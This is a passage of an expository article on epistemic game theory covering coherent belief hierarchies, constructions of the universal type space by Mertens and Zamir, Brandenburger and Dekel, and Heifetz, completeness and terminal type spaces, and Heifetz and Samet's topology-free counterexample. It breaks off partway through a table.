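Unfolding a type gives a hierarchy of beliefs. An analyst who starts with a player's beliefs must instead ask whether any type generates them. According to Manea (2016), in *Bayesian Games*, researchers are often in this position because many situations have no earlier stage at which players received signals that could serve as types. The answer also affects existing results because, as Siniscalchi points out, theorists usually state assumptions about beliefs as assumptions about types. This loses no generality only if type spaces can represent every hierarchy a player could have.

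### Coherence

Type spaces exclude some hierarchies. Second-order beliefs are joint, so Ann's first-order and second-order beliefs in the auction both assign a probability to Bob's value being 4. These two probabilities could differ in an arbitrary hierarchy, which is just a list of measures, but they must be equal in any hierarchy that comes from a type space.

Suppose Ann's first-order belief gives the value 4 probability 0.25. She thinks Bob either finds her two possible values equally likely or is certain that hers is 8. The table shows two second-order beliefs she might have:

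| Second-order belief | Bob's value | He finds her values equally likely | He is certain hers is 8 | Marginal on his value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coherent | 8 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Incoherent | 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Incoherent | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both give probability 0.60 to Bob's finding her values equally likely, but only the coherent one agrees with her first-order belief about his value. In general, a hierarchy (μ¹, μ², μ³, …) is coherent if, for every k ≥ 2,

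marginal of μᵏ on the domain of μᵏ⁻¹ = μᵏ⁻¹.

If Ann's beliefs are incoherent, she may have no definite best reply. Suppose her value is 8 and she expects Bob to bid 2 if his value is 4 and 6 if it is 8. Under her first-order belief, a bid of 2 earns her an expected 0.75 and a bid of 6 earns 1.25. Under her incoherent second-order belief, the same bids earn 1.8 and 1.6, so 2 becomes the better bid. Siniscalchi asks which of the two beliefs we should use to judge whether she is rational, and regards coherence as part of what it means to have beliefs about beliefs. Types generate only coherent hierarchies, so the remaining question is whether every coherent hierarchy comes from some type.

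### Utility functions as a compact set

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, set out to build, from S alone, a set in which every point describes the true element of S and everything each player believes. They consider n players, all uncertain about the same S. A point of S can be a full list of the players' available choices and payoff functions. They assume only that S is compact.

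The assumption is easy to satisfy when players have finitely many choices. In the auction there are four combinations of bids, so a utility function consists of four numbers. Adding 2 to every utility and dividing by 5 puts them all between 0 and 1 without changing any best reply. The utility function becomes (1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6) for a bidder with value 8 and (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.2) for a bidder with value 4. Each utility function with values between 0 and 1 is a point in a four-dimensional cube, so a pair of them, one for each bidder, is a point in an eight-dimensional cube. This cube is compact because it is bounded and includes its boundary. In the clothing game, which has nine combinations of colours, the corresponding cube has eighteen dimensions.

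For the general case, Mertens and Zamir collect all other unknown parameters in a compact set S₀. An outcome is a combination of these parameters with everyone's choices. If C is the set of outcomes and [0, 1]^C the set of all functions from C to the numbers between 0 and 1, they take

S = S₀ × ([0, 1]^C)ⁿ,

which is compact even if C is infinite. This requires bounded utilities. Mertens and Zamir justify the bound by applying expected utility theory to lotteries with infinitely many prizes. With unbounded utilities, such a lottery could have an infinite expected utility, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. The set S contains many utility functions that nobody would take seriously, but this does no harm, because players can give them probability 0.

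### Building the space order by order

Suppose the painting is either genuine and worth 8 to both bidders, or a copy and worth 4 to both. Neither bidder knows which, so S = {4, 8}.

The construction starts with Y₀ = S. The next space, Y₁, adds each player's first-order belief. A point of Y₁ is a triple such as (4, 0.3, 0.6), which means that the painting is a copy, Ann gives this probability 0.3, and Bob gives it 0.6. Y₁ consists of two squares, one for each value of the painting, with Ann's probability along one side and Bob's along the other.

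A point of Y₂ consists of a point of Y₁ and, for each player, a probability measure over Y₁. Each point of Y₁ is a triple that includes Ann's own first-order belief, so her second-order belief covers her own beliefs as well as Bob's. Mertens and Zamir impose two conditions on this second-order belief.

- **Agreement with lower orders.** The marginal of her new belief on everything that her previous belief covered must equal that previous belief.
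- **Certainty of her own beliefs.** Her new belief must give probability 1 to her having the previous belief that she actually has.

Suppose Ann's first-order belief is 0.3. A second-order belief that gives probability 0.3 to (4, 0.3, 0.6) and 0.7 to (8, 0.3, 0.2) meets both conditions. If the second triple were (8, 0.9, 0.2), the belief would still agree with her first-order belief about the painting, but Ann would think it 70 percent likely that her own probability for a copy is 0.9, although it is 0.3.

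Later spaces follow the same rule. Y_k consists of all points in

Y_{k−1} × Δ(Y_{k−1})ⁿ

for which every player's new belief meets both conditions. If a sequence of points meets the conditions and converges, the limit meets them too. Y_k is therefore a closed part of a compact space, which makes it compact as well.

Ann's belief at each order is a measure over the previous space, which contains only coherent combinations of beliefs. She therefore assigns zero probability to Bob's being incoherent.

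### Extending a belief by one order

A player's beliefs might still fit together up to order 5, say, while no sixth-order belief fits with them. Mertens and Zamir rule this out with a lemma about extending measures. Let D be a compact set of permitted pairs (a, b), and let q be a probability measure over the a's. There is a probability measure on D with marginal q if and only if q gives probability 1 to the a's that occur in at least one permitted pair.

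If there are finitely many a's, one can choose a permitted partner b for each and give the pair (a, b) the probability q(a). With infinitely many, an arbitrary choice of partners might not produce a measure, so Mertens and Zamir work with averages of functions. The measure q fixes the average of every continuous function that depends only on a. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends these averages to all continuous functions on D, and Riesz's representation theorem then gives a measure on D that produces them.

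In the example, Ann's second-order belief puts positive probability on two triples, (4, 0.3, 0.6) and (8, 0.3, 0.2). A third-order belief has to add second-order beliefs for both players to each triple. Bob's are easy to supply. In the first triple he assigns probability 0.6 to a copy, so he could have any second-order belief that agrees with this, for example one in which he is certain that Ann's probability is 0.5.

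Both triples must give Ann the second-order belief she actually has. This could fail only if one of them gave her a different first-order belief, which would not agree with her actual second-order belief. But she is certain of her own first-order belief, so it is 0.3 in both. The same argument works at every later order. When she considers infinitely many cases possible, the lemma provides the measure.

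Heifetz (1993), in *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*, replaced this proof with an explicit construction. It starts with any element of S, for example the copy. To extend Ann's first-order belief, it keeps her odds on the painting and makes her certain that Bob is certain it is a copy. To extend a second-order belief, it keeps everything in that belief and also makes her certain that Bob is certain that she is certain it is a copy. Continuing in this way gives one extension at every order, and there are usually many others. The construction doesn't use the Hahn–Banach theorem and works even if S is not compact.

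### The limit and its two equations

Mertens and Zamir then form the projective limit of the spaces Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, which they call Y. A point of Y is an infinite sequence with one point from each space, each extending the one before. Because every finite sequence can be extended, Y is not empty, and each point of each Y_k is part of some point of Y. A point of Y is called a state of the world, and it consists of one element of S and a complete hierarchy for every player.

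Ann's hierarchy in such a state is an infinite list of measures, but a type should have a single measure. To find it, we start with a quantity that depends on only finitely many orders, such as Bob's probability that the painting is a copy. Under Ann's second-order belief, the average of this quantity is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. Her third-order belief and all later ones give the same average because each agrees with the one before it. Her hierarchy thus determines the average of every continuous function that depends on finitely many orders. These functions come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on Y, so her hierarchy determines the averages of those functions too. By Riesz's theorem, exactly one measure on Y gives all these averages.

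T is the set of all measures that arise in this way. It is the same for each player, and Mertens and Zamir call it the universal type space. Their Theorem 2.9 includes two equations:

Y = S × Tⁿ

T = Δ(S × Tⁿ⁻¹)

The equals signs stand for a one-to-one matching between the two sides that is continuous in both directions.

According to the equation for Y, the states of the world are all the combinations of an element of S with one type for each player. Every combination is allowed because the two conditions on Ann's beliefs concern only her own sequence of measures and don't connect it with the truth or with Bob's actual beliefs. Y therefore contains states in which the painting is a copy while both bidders are certain that it is genuine, and states in which each is certain of something false about the other.

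By the equation for T, a type is a probability measure over S and the other players' types, as Harsanyi wanted. Ann's measure on Y also covers her own type, but she is certain of that, so omitting it loses no information. Conversely, any probability measure over S and the others' types determines a hierarchy of beliefs. The measure's marginal on S is the first-order belief. Its marginal on S and the others' first-order beliefs, together with certainty about one's own first-order belief, is the second-order belief, and so on. This hierarchy meets both conditions at every order, so it belongs to a type in T. Every possible belief about S and the others' types is thus the belief of some type, a property theorists now call completeness.

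Mertens and Zamir define each Y_k using only S and the spaces before it, and obtain T from the whole sequence. The equation for T, which has T on both sides, is then a fact about a set they have already constructed. As a definition it would be circular, because one would need to know what types are before one could say what a type is. Similarly, x = 1 + x/2 has x on both sides, but one can approach its solution, 2, by starting with 1 and repeatedly halving the number and adding 1, which gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on.

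Some equations of this form have no solution. If a type were an arbitrary *set* of pairs, each consisting of an element of S and a type of the other player, no set T could contain all types, because every set has more subsets than elements by Cantor's theorem. Probability measures avoid this problem for the kinds of S considered here. On a Polish space, for example, there are no more probability measures than real numbers.

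*Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* attributes each type's infinite hierarchy of beliefs to this circularity, since a type is a belief about types, which are themselves beliefs about types. Mertens and Zamir prove that any other pair of spaces satisfying the same two equations maps continuously onto theirs, which is in this sense the smallest solution.

Since S contains everyone's utility function and each player has beliefs about all of S, the universal type space includes players who are unsure of their own utilities. Mertens and Zamir show how to exclude them. In the auction with private values, suppose S consists of the four pairs of values that Ann and Bob might have, and we admit only first-order beliefs in which each player is certain of his or her own value. If Ann's value is 8, she must then give total probability 1 to the pairs in which it is 8. Part of Theorem 2.9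 lets one extend this kind of restriction to all higher orders. The result is a belief-closed subset of Y in which all players know their own utilities, are certain that the others know theirs, and so on.

### Brandenburger and Dekel's construction

Brandenburger and Dekel published another construction in 1993, and World Scientific later reprinted their paper as *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (2023). Mertens and Zamir admit only consistent beliefs at each order, whereas Brandenburger and Dekel start with all hierarchies, including incoherent ones, and then remove those that do not belong.

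They assume that S is Polish. With two players, Ann's first-order belief is a measure over X₀ = S, and each later domain adds one more order of Bob's beliefs:

X_k = X_{k−1} × Δ(X_{k−1})

These domains don't contain Ann's own beliefs, so we don't need a separate condition that she is certain of them. Let H be the set of all sequences of measures, one on each of X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. The two players' hierarchies have the same form, so we can use H for both.

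The next step is to combine the infinitely many measures in a coherent hierarchy into one. Brandenburger and Dekel do this with Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which Oyama (2015) states in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, a set of lecture slides on their paper. Suppose that Z₀, Z₁, Z₂ and so on are Polish spaces, and that there is a probability measure on each of Z₀, Z₀ × Z₁, Z₀ × Z₁ × Z₂ and so on. If each measure is a marginal of the next, exactly one measure on the infinite product has all of them as marginals.

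The standard illustration of Kolmogorov's theorem is a fair coin, for which every sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. By the theorem, these probabilities determine a measure over infinite sequences of tosses. This measure assigns a probability to the event that the share of heads approaches one half, even though no finite number of tosses can determine whether it does.

For Ann, Z₀ is S, Z₁ contains Bob's possible first-order beliefs, Z₂ contains his possible second-order beliefs, and so on. Her hierarchy is coherent if and only if each of her measures is a marginal of the next. A coherent hierarchy therefore determines a single measure over S × H, which covers S and Bob's entire hierarchy. Brandenburger and Dekel prove that this gives a one-to-one correspondence, continuous in both directions, between the coherent hierarchies and the measures in Δ(S × H).

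This is not yet a type space, because H still contains incoherent hierarchies. Suppose that Ann is certain that Bob's first-order belief assigns probability 0.25 to the painting's being a copy and that his second-order belief assigns it probability 0.60. Her own hierarchy can still be coherent. The problem first appears in her third-order belief, which is the first to cover both of Bob's beliefs. No type generates her hierarchy, because a type of Ann assigns probabilities to types of Bob, and each type of Bob generates a coherent hierarchy.

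A coherent hierarchy therefore need not have a type. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe the same difficulty by noting that only coherent hierarchies correspond to a measure over S and the other player's hierarchies. If Ann thinks Bob's hierarchy is incoherent, the hierarchy she attributes to him has no such measure, so what she thinks he believes about her hierarchy is undefined.

Even if Ann is certain that Bob is coherent, she may still think that he doubts *her* coherence. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore impose the certainty requirement at every order. Let H¹ be the set of coherent hierarchies. H² contains the hierarchies in H¹ whose measure gives probability 1 to S × H¹, H³ contains those whose measure gives probability 1 to S × H², and so on. The set H* contains the hierarchies that belong to all of these sets. A player with a hierarchy in H* is coherent, is certain that the other player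 is coherent, is certain that the other player is certain of this, and so forth. Brandenburger and Dekel call this condition common knowledge of coherency, but they require certainty, in the sense of probability 1, rather than knowledge.

They then prove that

H* = Δ(S × H*),

which for two players is Mertens and Zamir's equation for T. The proof is short. If Ann's hierarchy is in H*, her measure gives probability 1 to each of the sets S × H¹, S × H² and so on. It then gives probability 1 to their intersection, S × H*, because countably many events of probability 0 have probability 0 even when taken together. Conversely, any measure over S × H* comes from a coherent hierarchy, and that hierarchy passes every step.

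H* is therefore a type space whose types are hierarchies. As Siniscalchi notes, the hierarchy that each type generates is the type itself. This solves the converse problem for Polish S. Some type generates a hierarchy if and only if the hierarchy is coherent and displays common certainty of coherence. The "only if" part holds because every type in any type space considers only types with coherent hierarchies possible, as do the types it considers possible, and so on.

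Common certainty of coherence is a much weaker assumption than common belief in rationality. It doesn't restrict what a player thinks about utilities or about the other player's first-order beliefs. Any first-order and second-order beliefs that agree with each other can be extended to a full hierarchy in H*, for example by Heifetz's recipe.

De Vito (2010), in *Three Essays on Epistemic Game Theory*, proved that the two constructions lead to the same space. Mertens and Zamir never mention common certainty of coherence, but their players have it because each belief is a measure over combinations already required to be coherent. De Vito also pointed out a gap in the 1993 proof. The sets H¹, H², H³ and so on get smaller, and nobody had shown that their intersection is non-empty. For example, the sets of numbers above 1, above 2, and so on are all non-empty, yet no number belongs to all of them.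 This can't happen with closed, non-empty sets in a compact space, but Brandenburger and Dekel assume only that S is Polish.

De Vito filled the gap with a projective limit, as in Mertens and Zamir's construction, and considered such a limit necessary for a formal proof. But a simple example from Heifetz seems to be enough to show that H* isn't empty. In it, a player is certain that the painting is a copy, certain that the other player is certain of this, and so on. This hierarchy is coherent, and it assigns probability 1 to the other player having the same hierarchy. So if it is in H¹, it is also in H², then in H³, and so on, and therefore in H*.

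### Compact, Polish and Hausdorff spaces

With finitely many choices and utilities between 0 and 1, S is both compact and Polish, so an analyst can use either construction. In larger games the choice may matter, because neither assumption implies the other. If the painting's value could be any real number, S would be Polish but not compact. If bids could be any number in an interval, the set of all functions from outcomes to numbers between 0 and 1 would be compact but not Polish. If the analyst admitted only continuous utility functions in such a game and measured the distance between two functions by their largest difference, the resulting space would be Polish but not compact.

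Mertens and Zamir's version also needs a correction, because they treat the set of all probability measures on a compact space as compact, which De Vito notes is not always true. The set of regular probability measures is compact. A measure is regular if every measurable set has compact subsets with almost the same probability. Every probability measure on a compact *metric* space is regular, so the correction makes no difference to games with finitely many choices.

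Heifetz's extension covers both constructions. It assumes that S is Hausdorff (any two distinct points lie in open sets that do not overlap) and that beliefs are regular. Heifetz motivates the extension with players who are unsure about a number between 0 and 1 and together observe a signal that it lies in a particular set. If they learn that the number is rational, the set of remaining numbers is neither compact nor Polish.

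The main new step is a proof that the regular measures on a Hausdorff space themselves form a Hausdorff space under a suitable notion of convergence, so the same argument can be applied at every order. Métivier's generalization of Kolmogorov's theorem then combines the orders into a single measure. If S is compact Hausdorff or Polish, Heifetz's notion of convergence is the usual weak one. Regularity is essential because the extension theorem can fail without it. Heifetz found it surprising that a theorem that seems to be only about measures depends on topology.

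| Construction | S | Beliefs | When it excludes incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and Zamir | Compact | Regular measures, after De Vito's correction | At each order |
| Brandenburger and Dekel | Polish | All Borel probability measures | After forming all hierarchies |
| Heifetz | Hausdorff | Regular measures | At each order |

The universal type space is older than Mertens and Zamir's paper, although theorists often name it after them. Siniscalchi credits the first constructions to Armbruster and Böge (1979), Böge and Eisele (1979), and Mertens and Zamir. Heifetz describes all three as assuming a compact S. Mertens and Zamir mention the earlier work and explain that Böge's group included players' choices in S because it was mainly interested in equilibria. The construction works the same way for such an S, which is still compact if the set of utility functions is compact and each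 player has finitely many choices.

*Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) uses coherent hierarchies as types in games where each player is uncertain about the other's strategy and the strategy sets are Polish. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with a continuum of players, such as models of a large market. No single player matters in such a game, so a second-order belief is about the state of nature and the distribution of first-order beliefs across the population. Each second-order belief must still have the player's first-order belief as its marginal, and similar conditions hold at higher orders. The paper shows that if the set of states of nature is compact and metrizable, a single compact metrizable type space contains all hierarchies that meet these conditions.

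## What it means for a type space to contain every type

The universal type space contains every hierarchy that a type can generate, but analysts usually work with a type space small enough to write down. As in the auction with one type for each bidder, this can rule out choices that are rationalizable. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, show this with a game in which Ann and Bob know each other's utilities, so that S contains only choices. Ann's utility comes first in each cell:

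| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Right gives Bob less than left whatever Ann does. Once right is ruled out, down gives Ann less than up. The rationalizable choices are therefore up and middle for Ann, and left and centre for Bob.

Suppose each player has only one type. Ann's type is certain that Bob goes left, and Bob's is certain that Ann goes up. Both have common belief in rationality, and Ann's only best reply is up and Bob's is left. Middle is also rationalizable for Ann, but she doesn't choose it in this model because her only type gives centre no probability. The game allows Ann to give centre positive probability, but the analyst excluded that belief by omitting any type that holds it. In the resulting model, both players are also certain that Ann doesn't hold it.

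Friedenberg and Keisler then add types, including a type of Ann that is certain that Bob goes centre because he expects middle, and a type of Bob that is certain that Ann goes middle because she expects centre. With these types, common belief in rationality allows all four rationalizable choices. As in Bach and Perea's proof, one can build such a type space for any finite game from its list of rationalizable choices. Friedenberg and Keisler don't accept this as a justification of rationalizability, since the analyst would be using the rationalizable choices to pick the types. They want a condition that guarantees enough types without mentioning the game's utilities.

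### Type morphisms and three conditions

To compare two type spaces, we need a way to match their types. A type morphism consists of a map τ₁ from Ann's types in one space to her types in the other, and a similar map τ₂ for Bob. There are two routes from a type t of Ann to a belief in the second space. One can look up t's belief in the first space and replace each of Bob's types by its image under τ₂. Or one can go straight to the type τ₁(t) and look up its belief. The maps form a type morphism if both routes lead to the same measure for every type of either player. Writing ĝ₁ for Ann's belief map in the second space, this means for finite type spaces that

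ĝ₁(τ₁(t))(s, r) = Σ g₁(t)(s, t*),

where the sum runs over all types t* of Bob with τ₂(t*) = r.

A type morphism maps the one-type model of the game into the larger one, sending Ann's type to the type that expects left and Bob's to the type that expects up. No type morphism goes the other way, because Ann's type that expects centre would have to map to one that expects left. Type morphisms leave S unchanged, so they preserve first-order beliefs and, by induction, whole hierarchies.

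A type space is terminal if every type space on the same S has exactly one type morphism into it. Brandenburger introduced a second condition, completeness, which requires every probability measure over S and the others' types to be the belief of some type. A third condition requires the space to generate every coherent hierarchy with common certainty of coherence. The meaning of "terminal" varies between papers. Friedenberg and Keisler use it for a type space that generates every hierarchy that any type generates, while *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) uses it for what Heifetz and Samet called universal.

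The one-type model fails all three conditions. In fact, no finite type space is complete once S leaves a player anything to be uncertain about, because there are then infinitely many measures. If S is Polish, the conditions are related as follows:

| Type space | Is it complete? | Does it generate every hierarchy? |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Yes | Yes |
| Complete, with compact type sets and continuous belief maps | Yes | Yes |
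| Complete, with Polish type sets | Yes | Every finite-order belief, but not always every hierarchy |
| Generates every hierarchy | Not always | Yes |

A terminal type space generates every hierarchy because every type space, including the universal one, has a type morphism into it. This depends on the assumption about S. Without topological assumptions, a universal type space still exists, as Heifetz and Samet proved, but some coherent hierarchies may not describe any type.

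### Why terminal type spaces are complete

We can build a second type space from a terminal type space T. Ann's new types are all the measures over S and Bob's types in T, and Bob's new types are defined likewise. Each new type must also have a belief about the other player's *new* types. For Ann's types, we replace each of Bob's old types in the measure with that old type's belief, which is one of his new types.

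The map that sends each type in T to its belief is a type morphism from T to the new space. Since T is terminal, there is also a type morphism f from the new space to T. Composing the two gives a type morphism from T to itself. The identity map is also a type morphism from T to itself, and only one can exist, so the composition sends each type to itself.

For any measure μ over S and Bob's old types, f(μ) is one of Ann's types in T. We find its belief by starting with μ, replacing each of Bob's types with that type's belief, and applying f. This is the round trip again, so the result is μ. Every measure is therefore the belief of some type. Category theorists call this argument Lambek's lemma. Martin Meier proved that the universal type space is also complete in the setting without topology, using a construction in which states are consistent sets of sentences about who assigns what probability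 to what.

The argument needs the type morphism to be unique. Suppose S has a single element, so that only one hierarchy exists. Let Ann have one type and Bob two, t and t′, and let Ann be certain that Bob's type is t. This type space generates the only hierarchy, and every other type space has a type morphism into it that sends all of Bob's types to t. But no type of Ann gives t′ positive probability, so the type space isn't complete. It isn't terminal either, since a type of Bob that Ann considers impossible could go to t′ instead, which would give a second morphism.

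Examples like this one require duplicates, meaning two types of the same player that share a hierarchy. If there are no duplicates and the type sets are Polish, a type space that generates every hierarchy is a relabelled copy of the universal type space and is therefore complete.

The same example shows that a map can preserve hierarchies without being a type morphism. Suppose each player has one type in the first space, and we map Bob's type to t′. His hierarchy stays the same, but Ann's relabelled belief assigns probability 1 to t′, while her type in the second space assigns probability 1 to t. *When do types induce the same belief hierarchy?* loosens the definition to a generalized type morphism, which allows such maps. One type space is contained in another exactly when a generalized type morphism exists between them.

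### From completeness to hierarchies

According to Siniscalchi, theorists who use a universal type space to study solution concepts often choose it because it is complete. Completeness is also convenient because it can be defined without referring to hierarchies or other type spaces. Friedenberg (2010), in *When do type structures contain all hierarchies of beliefs?*, asked whether a condition of this kind can identify the type spaces that contain all hierarchies. A complete type space generates every finite-order belief if its type sets are Polish, and every hierarchy if its type sets are compact and its belief maps continuous. De Vito (2023), in *Complete conditional type structures*, extended the result to conditional beliefs.

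Trying to find a type of Ann with a given hierarchy shows where each assumption is needed. Any measure on S is the marginal of some measure on S and Bob's types, so by completeness Ann has a type with the right first-order belief. To match the second-order belief, we replace each of Bob's first-order beliefs with one of his types that has it. By completeness, Ann has a type with the resulting measure. If there are infinitely many beliefs to replace, the choice of types must be regular enough to yield a measure, which is possible when the type sets are Polish. The same step works at every later order.

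However, this may produce a different type of Ann at each order. Let K₁ be the set of her types that match the hierarchy at order 1, K₂ the set of those that match it up to order 2, and so on. Each set is non-empty and contains the next, but a type with the whole hierarchy must belong to all of them. If the belief maps are continuous, these sets are closed, and if Ann's type set is also compact, at least one type belongs to every set.

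### A complete type space without common belief in rationality

Friedenberg and Keisler showed that compactness and continuity are both needed. They consider finite two-player games in which no choice is optimal under all beliefs, including the game above. For every such game, they construct a complete type space with Polish type sets and continuous belief maps in which no type has common belief in rationality.

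A type in this space is an infinite sequence of natural numbers. The first number encodes which of the player's choices are optimal. The second limits the number of orders at which the player believes in rationality. The remaining numbers distinguish beliefs that share these two features. Friedenberg and Keisler divide the measures over choices and types into classes in the same way, and map each class of types continuously onto the matching class of measures. Together these maps reach every measure, so the type space is complete. But the second number is always finite, so every type's belief in rationality fails at some order.

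Completeness does not prevent this, because it requires only beliefs about the types that exist. Bob has no type that believes in rationality at every order, so Ann has no type that is certain he does, since no measure gives probability 1 to an empty set. A hierarchy can therefore be missing for one player because the hierarchies it refers to are missing for the other.

Some of the missing hierarchies are very simple. In the one-type model, for example, Ann is certain that Bob goes left, certain that he is certain she goes up, and so on. Any type with this hierarchy has common belief in rationality, so the complete type space contains no such type. But for every finite order, it contains a type of Ann that agrees with the hierarchy up to that order.

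Friedenberg and Keisler get a compact version by relabelling the types as infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The relabelling is one-to-one and keeps measurable sets measurable, so the types generate the same hierarchies as before. The type sets are now compact, but the belief maps are no longer continuous and the sets K₁, K₂ and so on need not be closed. We can therefore learn little about players' beliefs from compactness alone. However, a type space that is compact, continuous and complete contains every hierarchy.

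If the type sets need not be Polish, even second-order beliefs may be missing. Every complete type space generates all finite-order beliefs that occur in countable type spaces. But Friedenberg and Keisler proved that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, don't imply that every complete type space with continuous belief maps generates all second-order beliefs. Suppose Bob thinks Ann's probability for left could be anything from 0 to 1, and spreads his probability evenly over that interval. A type with this belief needs a measure spread over uncountably many types of Ann. If every set of her types is measurable, the usual axioms don't guarantee that such a measure exists. A type space could then have a type for every measure that exists and still have no type of Bob with this belief.

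Set theory also matters when the game itself is infinite. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* extends the link between rationalizability and common belief in rationality to a class of infinite games. For games with less regular payoffs and arbitrary Polish strategy sets, it assumes projective determinacy, which goes beyond the usual axioms of set theory.

An analyst who wants common belief in rationality to allow exactly the rationalizable choices of a finite game can avoid these difficulties. Friedenberg and Keisler prove that a type space is enough if it generates all the hierarchies that finite type spaces generate. This is because some finite type space supports all the rationalizable choices, and any type with the same hierarchy as one of its types supports the same choices. The condition is weaker than generating every hierarchy, and the analyst can meet it by keeping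 only the hierarchies that lie in finite belief-closed subsets of the universal type space.

### Small type spaces as context

Leaving out types is sometimes reasonable. Friedenberg and Meier (2008), in *The Context of the Game*, argue that a type space can describe the context in which people play. The game an analyst writes down usually follows earlier events, which may have made it obvious to the players that certain hierarchies don't occur. If Ann and Bob have chosen up and left for years, the one-type model may describe them better than the universal type space, even though both players would be better off with middle and centre.

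Friedenberg and Meier show that an analyst who doesn't know the context and adds types to be safe can miss some Bayesian equilibria. They consider type spaces that describe beliefs about payoffs, in which no two types of a player share a hierarchy. Any equilibrium of the larger type space remains one when we restrict it to the players' actual types, but an equilibrium among the actual types may not extend to the larger space.

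In one of their examples, each of two players has several old choices and one new choice. In the actual type space, each player has one type, which is certain of a particular payoff state. In that state, both players get a positive utility if both make old choices or both make the new one, and 0 otherwise, so there are equilibria with old choices and an equilibrium with new ones. The analyst adds types that give some probability to this state and the actual types, and the rest to other states and the other player's added types. In those other states, the old choices form a game with no equilibrium.

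If the actual types make old choices, the added types strictly prefer old choices too, so they would have to be in equilibrium in a game that has no equilibrium. Every equilibrium in which both actual types make old choices therefore disappears, even though the actual types' beliefs haven't changed and give the added types probability 0. The equilibrium in which everyone makes the new choice survives.

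To keep all the predictions, the analyst may need two copies of the actual types, one that the added types consider possible and one that they don't. The universal type space has only one copy, so in this respect it is too small. It can also be too large, because if the added types consider only one another possible and have no equilibrium among themselves, the larger type space has no equilibrium. Friedenberg and Meier suggest that analysts could instead look for equilibria separately within each belief-closed subset.

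These failures occur only in unusual games. If the sets of choices are compact, payoffs are continuous and the analyst adds only finitely many types, every equilibrium extends. The loss of equilibria in the example also depends on the equilibrium assumption that players correctly predict what each type will choose. Friedenberg and Meier show that rationalizable choices carry over between the two type spaces whenever both spaces have rationalizable choices.

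## Coherent hierarchies that no type represents

Every construction of the universal type space so far has used a topology on S. But a player can have beliefs about any measurable space, which is a set with a sigma-field and needs no notion of distance or convergence. If S is only a measurable space, a universal type space still exists, but it may leave out some coherent hierarchies.

### A universal type space without topology

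Mertens and Zamir started with hierarchies and had to prove that each determines a single measure. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, started with types instead. Every type in every type space on S generates a hierarchy, and they collected all these hierarchies into a set T*. To find the belief that goes with a hierarchy in T*, they took the measure of any type that generates it and replaced each of the other players' types with its hierarchy. The result is a countably additive measure because the type's own measure is.

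Types from two different type spaces may generate the same hierarchy, but the result does not depend on which type we pick. The hierarchy determines the probability of every event that concerns finitely many orders of belief. These events generate the sigma-field, and two countably additive measures that agree on them agree everywhere. The map that takes each type to its hierarchy is therefore a type morphism from any type space into T*, and it is the only one because type morphisms preserve hierarchies.

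Heifetz and Samet point out that the proof requires only that a measure of belief never give a larger event less weight and that it be continuous along increasing and decreasing sequences of events. Some theories of non-additive belief meet these conditions, but knowledge does not.

This construction gives no independent test of which hierarchies belong to T*. Every hierarchy in T* is coherent, because unfolding a type always produces a coherent hierarchy. But in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) found a measurable space S and a coherent hierarchy on it that belongs to no type in any type space.

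### Large sets that shrink to nothing

The example needs sets of numbers A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each containing the next, such that no number belongs to all of them. Each set must also have outer measure 1, which means that no collection of intervals with total length below 1 covers it. These sets can't all be measurable (have a well-defined length), because then each would have length 1 and so would their intersection, which is empty.

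The standard way to build such sets uses the axiom of choice. It groups the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, putting two in the same group if they differ by a rational number. Let V contain exactly one number from each group. Shifting V by each rational number in the interval, and subtracting 1 from any result that is 1 or more, gives copies of V that don't overlap and together cover the interval. We list these copies in a sequence and let Aₖ be what remains of the interval after we remove the first k.

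Every number lies in exactly one copy, so it is eventually removed, and the intersection of the sets Aₖ is empty. Yet the removed part never contains a set of positive length. If it did, we could shift the removed part to infinitely many non-overlapping positions in the interval, and the total length would be infinite. Each Aₖ therefore has outer measure 1, and we can draw a number "uniformly" from it, meaning that the probability that the number falls in an interval is the length of that interval.

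Andersen and Jessen used sets of this kind in 1948 to show that coherent measures need not have a limit. Consider lists whose first entry is in A₀, whose second is in A₁, and so on. For each n, draw a number uniformly from Aₙ₋₁ and use it for all of the first n entries. This gives a measure over lists of length n, and each measure is a marginal of the next.

A measure over infinite lists with all these marginals would, for every n, give probability 1 to the first n entries being equal. By countable additivity, it would give probability 1 to all entries being equal. But their common value would have to lie in every Aₖ, and no number does. Kolmogorov's theorem rules out such cases only when the sets are well behaved, for example Polish.

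### Chains of certainty

Andersen and Jessen could choose a new set for each place in the list. In a hierarchy of beliefs nobody has this freedom, because S determines the space of first-order beliefs, which in turn helps determine the space of second-order beliefs. Heifetz and Samet got round this by taking

S = A₀ × A₁ × A₂ × …,

so that a single state is an infinite list with one number from each set. We can think of the numbers as unknown parameters of the players' utility functions.

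They then used simple beliefs to encode sequences of states. A sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … means that the true state is s₀, Bob is certain that it is s₁, Bob is certain that Ann is certain that it is s₂, Bob is certain that Ann is certain that Bob is certain that it is s₃, and so on. Since different sequences describe different situations, a measure over sequences of n states can serve as an nth-order belief for Ann.

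The table shows what Ann believes about these states. Each letter stands for an independent uniform draw.

| | Entry from A₀ | Entry from A₁ | Entry from A₂ | Entry from A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | x | y | z | … |
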